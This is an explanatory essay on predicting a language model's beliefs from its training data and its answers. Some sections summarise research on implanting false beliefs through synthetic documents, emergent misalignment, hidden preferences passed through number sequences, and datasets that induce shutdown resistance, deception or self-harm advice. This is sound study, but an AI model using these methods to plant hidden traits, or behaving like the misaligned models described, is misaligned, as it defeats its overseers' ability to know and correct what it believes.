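This calculation treats the first network's probabilities as the true ones. In the other direction the divergence is 0.51, because "flood" is common under the second network's probabilities but unlikely under the first's. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over passages.

### Four phases of agreement and disagreement

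For about the first 16 of 143,000 training steps, the networks resemble each other because none of them has learned anything yet. Each gives every token nearly the same probability.

Between steps 16 and 256, the networks' predictions become much more alike. Each network learns how common every token is and predicts the common ones, almost regardless of the preceding text. Token frequencies don't depend on the order of the documents, so the runs end up making nearly the same predictions.

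From step 256 to about step 2,000, the networks begin to use context and their predictions diverge sharply, even though their average log loss falls throughout. Suppose that after some passage the next word is "drought" 60 percent of the time. Two networks that predict from word frequencies alone might both give it a probability of 0.1, so each has a loss 0.75 nats above that of the best forecast. Later, one gives it 0.4 and the other 0.8, and their excess losses fall to 0.08 and 0.10 nats. Both are now much closer to the true probability, but the divergence between them has risen from zero to 0.38.

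If the networks kept improving, their predictions would eventually have to converge. The earlier bound on total variation distance implies that two networks within 0.02 nats of the best possible loss would, on average, be within 0.1 of the true probabilities and within 0.2 of each other. But both networks would have to come that close, and their predictions could still differ widely on rare passages, which have little effect on the average.

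The fourth phase begins around step 2,000, when the runs slowly start to agree again. It coincides with the formation of *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a token in the passage and copy what followed it. Larger models reconverge faster. The smallest hardly reconverge and end about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the steep early changes overlap with a gradual increase in the size of the training steps, which may have affected the pattern. They found broadly the same phases when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They could confirm only the last two phases in a family of BERT models, which has no early checkpoints.

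Runs came to agree about common words and function words such as "the" and "with", but agreed less about nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they started. In examples from Fehlauer and colleagues, the divergence was 0.01 where the actual next token was "ptions", an ending that earlier letters nearly determine. It was about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking, such as "known" and "visual", and 2.87 for "LEY" in capitals. If these figures are in nats, 0.41 is slightly larger than the gap between the two networks that gave "drought" 0.9 and 0.5.

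An observer is usually interested in the words on which different runs agree least. In a passage about how people will cross the Atlantic in 1960, nearly any run would predict the "the" in "across the ocean", but the observer wants to know the probabilities of "aeroplane" and "steamer".

### A faulty run among the five

Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4. In both, the training loss suddenly jumped, and accuracy on test questions dropped well below that of the other eight. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. One of their five largest models, seed 3, was therefore an outlier, and it was in four of the ten possible pairs. They don't mention this in their paper.

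*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the final models from seeds 3 and 4 lay much further from the other runs than those runs did from each other. Including seed 3 therefore probably made the 410-million-parameter models look less alike than ordinary runs are. This strengthens the finding that larger models reconverge, since it appeared despite the outlier, but weakens the evidence about rare words and nouns at this size, since the faulty run may account for part of the disagreement. Seed 3 was not an outlier at the smaller sizes, so it does not explain why the smallest models failed to reconverge. Repeating the analysis without seed 3 would show how much the rare-word result depends on it.

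Kishino and colleagues left out both seeds and measured divergence over 10,000 texts from the Pile. They approximated it from the probabilities that models assign to whole texts and reported it in bits per byte.

| Models compared | Divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 410-million-parameter models with different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| The same model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
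| Two models of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 (median) |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 (median) |

Changing the seed therefore made less difference than changing the size. It also made less difference than rounding, although that comparison involves other models, most of them much larger. An observer would be better off knowing the architecture than the seed.

The texts averaged 972 bytes, so a difference of 0.1 bits per byte adds up to about 97 bits over a whole text. If one of two runs generated a text of that length, the wording would typically give overwhelming evidence of which run it was, even though their predictions for most single tokens were close.

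In the training curves, outputs diverged more slowly than weights late in training, which is favourable for an outsider who needs to know only the system's beliefs. The squared distance the weights had moved from an earlier point grew roughly in proportion to time. The corresponding divergence in outputs grew with about the 0.2 power of time, so doubling the interval increased it by only about 15 percent. One reason is that many different sets of weights compute the same function, so two networks can have very different weights and still hold similar beliefs.

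### Larger models and factual questions

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC Easy and SciQ. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. With four equally popular answers, chance alone gives 25 percent agreement, so two models with a kappa of 0.5 give the same answer to about 62 percent of questions. At the early peak, the models seem to have had the same wrong default answers.

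Apart from the two outliers, the runs had nearly the same overall accuracy. An observer could therefore have predicted quite well how many questions a new run would get right, but much less well which ones. However, small models often guess, so some of the disagreement may be on questions where none of them had a firm belief.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Their accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, and average prediction error on Wikipedia text were relatively stable. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. These models would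 be ideal for repeating Fehlauer and colleagues' measurements, but van der Wal and colleagues noted that the intermediate versions were not public.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a trained model keeps a statistical "fingerprint" of the biases it had before training. Models that started from different seeds kept distinct fingerprints even after training on the same data in the same order. The fingerprints also survived further training on other datasets. This shows that training doesn't erase the starting point, but the remaining trace could still have a negligible effect on any belief the observer cares about.

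Models from different companies differ in far more than their random seeds, and their training texts only partly overlap, yet *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they often give the same wrong answer. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random, but they agreed substantially more often. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, which is encouraging for an observer who wants to use one strong model to predict another.

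Some of this agreement may have little to do with shared beliefs, since one wrong option may be more tempting than the others to anyone who doesn't know the answer. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examines which questions 24 models got right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions, and it depended mainly on one small model. This is a reason for an observer to shuffle the options before treating agreement as evidence of a shared belief, although Ali's test does not directly measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer.

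### Why training is not conditioning

The seed can matter because of how training works. Consider a learner that stores a single number z and gives heads the probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). After each flip, *gradient descent* on the log loss adds x − q to z, where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. (This uses a step size of 1, much larger than is usual, so that the effect is visible.)

The learner starts at z = 0, which gives heads a probability q of 0.5. After heads and then tails, q goes to 0.62 and then to 0.47. After tails and then heads, it ends at 0.53. A Bayesian with a uniform prior ends at 1/2 either way, because its posterior depends only on the number of heads and tails. The order of a network's training documents can likewise affect what it ends up believing.

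The value of q also depends on how many times the learner trains on the same data. If it trains three times on the record of one flip that landed heads, q rises to 0.62, then 0.71, then 0.76, and with enough repetitions it approaches 1. The Bayesian moves to 2/3 after the first reading and stays there, because rereading the record provides no new evidence. The Pythia runs made roughly one pass through the Pile, but other developers repeat some or all of their data.

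The learner also stores only one value of z, while a Bayesian keeps a whole distribution. After one head and one tail, the Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.5, and another head raises this to 0.6. After a thousand heads and a thousand tails, the probability is also 0.5, but another head raises it only to 0.5002. If z = 0, another head moves the gradient learner to 0.62 in both cases, unless someone has reduced the step size. Developers do reduce it during training, but the Pythia runs followed a schedule fixed in advance, so the steps shrank regardless of how conclusive the evidence had become.

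This is compatible with the nearly Bayesian forecasts of the small transformers described earlier. Those networks averaged over the coin's possible biases while reading a prompt, but their training did not average over possible networks.

An observer who knew the exact order of the training data would still need to know the initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports three sets of five training runs for models with 300 million parameters. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the two sources had contributed independently, the last figure should have been about 0.0105. With only five runs in each set, these are rough estimates, but they suggest that any small disturbance early in training produces most of the variation. An observer with the seed,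 the code and the data could find out the system's beliefs by repeating the training, but only if she repeated it almost exactly.

### Training as sampling from a posterior

Although gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule, many runs taken together might still behave like draws from a Bayesian posterior. Give each possible set of weights θ a prior density ρ(θ), the distribution from which the initial weights come. If L(θ) is the total log loss on the training data, the network with weights θ gives those data the probability e^(−L(θ)). The posterior density is then proportional to

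ρ(θ) × e^(−L(θ)).

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gave an early argument for a connection between training and Bayesian inference. *Stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, computes each step from a small random batch of data, so the steps are noisy. With a constant step size, the weights approach a good solution and then keep moving around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of these weights approximates the posterior near that solution.

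In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues trained networks many times, each until it made no errors on its training data, and recorded how often training produced each function, or pattern of answers. They compared these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior for a learner that draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the data perfectly. The two correlated closely, though smaller differences remained. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, so the researchers concluded that the architecture, not SGD, is the main source of the networks' preference for simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) extended this work by comparing the complexity of the functions that SGD found with a Bayesian prediction.

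Drawing weights at random until the network fits the data is practical only for tiny problems. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses this "guess and check" method and compares it with a purely random function, which fits n yes-or-no examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 examples. Real networks can have better odds because their functions aren't purely random, but nobody could use the method for a corpus of 300 billion tokens.

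Later work has been more cautious. *Neural Redshift* (2024) called Mingard and colleagues' evidence preliminary. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says that real training probably does not sample from the posterior. If it did, the chance of ending at particular weights would depend only on the prior and the loss. SGD may not run long enough to reach every region it should, and its distribution has the wrong shape at small scales. The paper favours a weaker view, in which the architecture makes simple functions common among possible weights and the optimiser samples reasonably fairly from the weights with low loss.

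*Deep lifts* (2026) argues that networks drawn uniformly from those that fit their training data exactly can generalise to new data, as networks trained with SGD can. This supports the view that good generalisation doesn't depend on any special bias in SGD. The paper does not show that SGD reaches each function as often as random drawing would.

Even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, the observer would know only the distribution from which a system's beliefs were drawn. Suppose networks that answer "yes" to a question make up 90 percent of the posterior, and networks that answer "no" make up the rest. A Bayesian who averaged over all of them would give "yes" a probability of 0.9. A single trained network is one draw, so it answers either "yes" or "no", and two independent runs would disagree 18 percent of the time. The observer could train several networks on the same corpus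 and use the share that answer "yes" as her forecast. She could then expect to be right about nine times in ten on questions like this one, but only half the time on questions where her networks split evenly.

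## A model fine-tuned on new documents

Training several networks on a whole corpus to forecast one system takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning looks like an easier problem, because the observer can question the existing model as much as she likes and only has to forecast what the new documents will change. There may be a few hundred of these documents instead of many millions.

If fine-tuning worked like conditioning, the observer wouldn't need to train anything. She could paste the new documents into the original model's prompt, if they fit, and then ask her question.

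Fine-tuning, like all training, changes the model's distribution over texts, and every later prompt conditions the new distribution. Putting the documents in the original model's prompt can still roughly predict the effect of fine-tuning on them, and experiments that compare the two methods give some idea of how rough the prediction is.

### How fine-tuning changes the response to later evidence

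Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used fine-tuning to change how a model treats evidence in its prompt. They collected thousands of false facts and had other models write documents that treated each one as true. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these documents, putting each document's fact before it inside a special marker. They then put new false facts inside the marker and asked the model questions about them. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source.

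On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 9 percent. It rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000, although none of the training documents covered the tested facts. Part of the change was in whether the model cited the prompt as its source. In a smaller experiment, the original model followed 30 percent of new facts but did so without citing the prompt only 8 percent of the time. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, these figures rose to 57 and 32 percent.

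A Bayesian can also learn to trust a source, but its prior determines in advance how much it will trust each document. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, the outcome also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At the lowest of three rates, the model asserted the false facts only when the marker was present. At twice and four times that rate, it asserted them without the marker as well. A prior over texts doesn't include a learning rate, so an observer who had the documents and the original model's probabilities still could not have told these cases apart.

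The documents may also leave open what the model learns from them, which is the problem of underspecification again. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, approach it through *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics due to Sumio Watanabe. In this theory, the negative logarithm of the posterior weight of a solution is approximately

nℓ + λ ln n,

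where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss per example and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the smaller total gets more weight. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 10 higher. The simple solution wins until 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. The preferred solution can therefore change with the amount of data even if the kind of data stays the same. The formula describes a Bayesian posterior, so it applies to gradient descent only roughly at best.

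The starting model matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how well a model would behave on particular questions after narrow fine-tuning, using its activations on those questions before the fine-tuning. An outside observer can't see those activations, but she can use the original model's answers in a similar way.

### Documents that repeat a false fact

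It is easiest to predict what a model will believe when the documents state outright what they are meant to teach. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that a language model has written as if some false claim were true. For each of 24 claims, they usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

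A reader of these documents would predict that the model would repeat the claim, and it usually did. It also used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use that figure when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Models typically came to agree with the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though obvious falsehoods required more.

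Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on a false claim and asked it to reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Most beliefs survived, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An observer predicting this model's answers would have to specify whether it was being asked to solve a problem or criticise a text.

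Prompting was a poor predictor of this durability. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim and used the most effective one. The prompted model also applied the claim in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Pasting in the full description of the imaginary world worked even less well.

The original model's probabilities were more useful. Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This predicted how well fine-tuning implanted each of the 24 claims, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility on a ten-point scale were much weaker predictors. An observer can measure the probabilities without access to the model's internals if the company discloses output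 probabilities.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to credit famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this made little difference. It mattered much more whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. A human reader might have expected the sources to matter, as Dennett did when he traced false beliefs to the word of a trusted acquaintance.

Even with such explicit documents, a reader can miss the side effects of training on them. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. These models kept their beliefs under push-back better than the model that was given its facts in the prompt. But they lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", though none of the documents was written to teach this.

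### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. A reader of the data would have predicted more flawed code, but the models also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this broad effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. An observer who only catalogued the code's flaws would have made the same forecast in both cases. She would have predicted better by also considering what sort of assistant would provide flawed code without a warning.

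*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* locates much of the effect in a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. On this account, the flawed code mainly strengthens a character that the model could already play. In the same experiments, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made the misalignment worse.

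A forecast of "more misalignment" is still vague about which behaviours will change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed, and that a model with a low overall rate could still have a large shift in one behaviour. The paper used one fine-tuning run for each combination of model and data, so some of these differences may come from the training seed.

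In other cases, the data contains no bad behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples. Training on outdated names for birds led a model to answer as though it lived in the 19th century, and training on a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. An attentive reader might notice the link between the bird names and the 19th century, but business skills have no similarly visible link to dishonesty.

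### Traits carried by number sequences

Training data sometimes contains no visible sign of what a model will learn from it. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before. Someone who read all the training data would probably have predicted only that the model would get slightly better at continuing lists of numbers.

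*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A toy calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a network's weights contain one direction that raises its preference for cats and another that makes it favour certain digits. Both directions have length 1, and their inner product, or overlap, is 0.3. An instruction that moves the teacher by 1 along the cat direction then also raises its digit score by 0.3. A student with the same weights matches this by moving 0.3 along the digit direction, which raises its own preference for cats by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. In a different network the overlap might be −0.2, and learning the same numbers would lower the preference by 0.06. An observer can therefore use the numbers as evidence about the preference for cats only if they know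 the overlap, which depends on the weights.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly proposes that the student must share the structures that turned the teacher's bias into a pattern of digits. It also cites findings that shuffling the numbers in the replies destroys the signal. However, later work has transferred biases between different models through other kinds of text, so not every hidden effect needs a shared starting model.

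An observer who knows the secret instruction can still predict wrongly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested many traits together, such as favourite colours, and found that a student can pick up a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect also depends heavily on the training method. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner ones, whose width is the *rank*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The original model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time. After training, the rate was 1.0 percent at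 rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The wording of the system prompt mattered as much. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, which states the model's name and maker. When the test omitted that prompt, the rate was only 12.9 percent. When the training and test prompts both identified the model as ChatGPT, the rate reached 97.9 percent at rank 8. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact, which should reassure an observer who worries about hidden messages in every dataset. But their detailed results come from small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods OpenAI does not disclose.

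### Reactions and the beliefs behind them

Training data can also express a belief without stating it, and a reader then has a better chance of predicting what the model will believe. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. Wu and colleagues chose three pairs of such beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

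For each of the six beliefs, the researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events were the same for every belief, and words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions. To test the models, clinicians wrote 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. A model's choice was the reply it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

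The main test used questions on topics that the training had not covered, such as rules for living, coping and the causes of events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average. Training raised the share for the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Among replies with the same tone as the training, the trained belief accounted for 46 to 52 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance, so a general shift towards gloom or cheerfulness doesn't fully explain the increase. The exception was training on "unlovable", which moved the models even further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable". The clinicians also confused those two beliefs most often.

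The training prompt told each model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with no system prompt and with one that described a helpful assistant. The trained belief stayed above chance among replies of the same tone in all 30 combinations of ten models and three settings. In the two new settings, the shift was 44 to 88 percent of its original size.

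The training also changed what models did. Models trained on "incapable" chose "I don't know" on factual questions more often than those trained on "capable", by 7 to 16 percentage points across five sets of trained models. The two versions answered equally many questions correctly when that option was missing, so they knew about as much. Wu and colleagues predicted this effect in advance from Beck's theory, whereas a reader who saw only complaints about late buses might have predicted more complaints. They also predicted that models trained on "worthless" would state their own needs less often, which held in all five sets. Other predictions did less well. The "unlovable" pair had no clear effect on behaviour, and models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, contrary to the theory.

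Prompting predicted the effects of training much better here than it had for implanted facts. When Wu and colleagues put the belief in an untrained model's prompt, as a plain statement or a description of a persona, sometimes with training examples, the behavioural effects reappeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both failures were in Qwen3-8B, on tasks about competence. But the comparison used the strongest effect from several prompts, and an observer wouldn't know beforehand which prompt to trust. She would also have to recognise the belief in the data before she could write it into a prompt. The match between the prompted and trained models may also be superficial. On the clinicians' questions, controlling for similar wording removed the prompted model's specific shift towards the belief but not the trained model's.

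### Forecasts made before training

These cases are easier to explain afterwards than to predict, so several groups have tried to forecast the results before fine-tuning. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the original model on the new training examples and average its activations at the last token of each. They then multiply this average by a chosen strength, add it to the same model's activations while it answers test questions, and use the altered answers as the forecast. The method needs no training and used about 20 percent of the computing time of fine-tuning, but it reads and changes the base model's activations, so an observer who has only the evidence and the model's outputs can't use it.

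The test used datasets that still carried a hidden preference after people and language models had removed anything visibly related to the target. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
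| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

The forecast was good for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, it got the direction right but the size badly wrong, and for New York, it predicted a rise when the preference nearly vanished. Its average error over the four was 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change. Wang and colleagues also report the best result from a range of strengths, whereas a real forecaster would have to choose a strength before seeing the outcome.

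The baselines included two methods an outside observer could use: searching the data for keywords and having GPT-4o read it. Both scored zero on every dataset, meaning they detected no preference. A filter had removed every visible clue, so this result is expected and doesn't show that reading fails on ordinary data.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested reading on a wider range of data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster estimated the probability that a given dataset would clearly increase a given misbehaviour in a given model. The test used datasets and stronger models that had not been used to develop the forecasters.

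Leading language models did poorly when simply shown 100 examples and asked to predict whether the misbehaviour would increase. Chen and colleagues scored them by *AUROC*, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A model asked to forecast its own changes did worse than chance.

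Chen and colleagues' own system reached 0.80. In it, a language model searches the dataset and rates how coherently the examples push towards a specific misbehaviour and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these two ratings with how often the specific misbehaviour increased in earlier experiments and how often the target model already shows it. The formula relies almost entirely on the general misbehaviour rating, which fits the finding that narrow training can strengthen a whole character. The system's *Brier score*, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. About 22 percent of the test cases were positive, so always forecasting 22 percent would have scored about 0.17.

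An outside observer could use this method, since it requires the documents and the original model's answers but not its activations. She would also need the results of many earlier fine-tuning runs, which can come from other models. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did, so data with visible flaws may have fairly similar effects on different models, even though number sequences do not.

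To make the forecast hard, Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find datasets that look like ordinary training material but induce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. They kept 6,575 of these datasets. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers identified an induced behaviour in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. A leading language model did so in 86 percent.

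A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the near-chance scores in Chen and colleagues' test. Ye and colleagues' participants chose between behaviours that someone had already named, while Chen and colleagues' forecasters had to judge whether an effect would occur at all and exceed the ordinary drift from harmless fine-tuning. An observer who reads a new dataset with no list of suspected behaviours has a harder task than either group, because she must first think of the behaviour that might change.

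## Inferring beliefs from a model's answers instead of its evidence

An observer who can question the trained model can try to infer its beliefs from its answers, without reading its training data. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicts its other answers.

One prompt describes a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease and has a body mass index of 24.4. The model has to estimate the probability that he has chronic kidney disease. Other prompts describe the same man, but the model has to make a decision, such as whether to screen him.

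### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for each case: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-step scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision is whether to screen the patient. In four others, the model should screen him if the probability of disease is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 percent. Another four are whether to take a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if he has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't. In the last four, missing a sick patient is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy one.

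These decisions can be matched by their probability thresholds. A bet that gains 9 points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 10 percent, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1, and a screening decision with a cost ratio of 9 has the same threshold. Suppose the model screens the man at thresholds of 5 and 10 percent but not at 20 or 33.3 percent. Its probability is presumably between 10 and 20 percent, so an observer would expect it to accept the bet that gains 9 points and decline the one that gains 4.

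Real answers are noisier, so Smolin and Wilder treat the belief as a *latent variable*, a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that affects every answer about a case. For yes-or-no decision j, their formula is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z),

where aⱼ = 1 means "yes" and logit(p) is the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. They require βⱼ to be positive, so a higher z always makes a "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) is −αⱼ/βⱼ, which gives its effective threshold. A larger βⱼ makes the change from "no" to "yes" around that threshold sharper.

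For example, if the effective threshold is 0.1 and β is 2, a model with z = 0.05 screens the patient with probability 0.18, and one with z = 0.2 does so with probability 0.84. The numerical estimates fix the scale of z because the formula assumes that they vary randomly around z. Without restrictions like these, any set of answers would pass the test, because the digits of a single number could list all 16 answers.

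### How well the inferred belief predicts other answers

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. The first domain used patients from a US national health survey. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify which players are secretly werewolves, and the question was whether a particular player was one. In the third, the model read about a social-science experiment and judged whether one condition would produce a higher average outcome than another.

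Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the formula separately for each model and domain and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgments.

They scored the predictions by *concordance* and *R²*. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would average 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, compared with always predicting the average. Highly capable models had concordances of 0.8 to 0.95 and R² values of 60 to 90 percent. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second latent variable or using more flexible curves made almost no difference.

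These scores alone don't establish that z works like a probability. A vague sense of how ill each patient looked could also put the patients in a consistent order. A harder test was *zero-shot* prediction, in which the formula had to cover kinds of question that had played no part in fitting it. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate α and β for each decision with shared ones and inserted the threshold τ implied by the instructions:

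logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)].

An observer could fit this to thresholds and cost ratios for kidney patients and Werewolf players, then use it to predict bets on experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate for new kinds of decision, new domains, and both at once. AUROC (concordance for yes-or-no answers) was close to 1, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Less capable models became considerably harder to predict.

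The weaker models' effective thresholds also differed from the instructed ones. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision described another way. This framing effect largely disappeared in the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely. An observer of a weaker model can still use its stated probabilities to rank patients, but she can't assume that the model will act on them.

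For the best models, an observer may need to ask only one question. In Smolin and Wilder's results, the stated probability alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

### Beliefs that differ between conversations

The models were prompted to reason before answering, which can change the belief the observer is trying to measure. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model could therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient in two conversations.

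Answers from one conversation still helped predict answers from another about the same case, which suggests that the underlying model contributes something stable. But answers given after the same reasoning were usually better predictors, sometimes by a large margin. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation, not to the abstract model. He credits this entity with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether it has a mind. An observer who wants to predict what a model will say in a particular conversation should use evidence from that conversation if possible.

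The study covers only questions with two possible answers and decisions made in one step. A single number can express a belief about whether a player is a werewolf, but a belief about a coin's bias requires a distribution. The results also don't show how a model would act over a long task in which it could gather more evidence.

### Different processes behind the same answers

Different internal processes can produce the same answers. A model might estimate the patient's risk and compare it with each threshold, or it might imitate how doctors write about men of his age. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this makes behaviour weaker evidence about language models than about people. Researchers already know a good deal about which mental strategies people might plausibly use and how attention, motivation and memory affect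 their performance. They know much less about the strategies a language model might have learned, or about how its answers depend on its training data and the format of the prompt.

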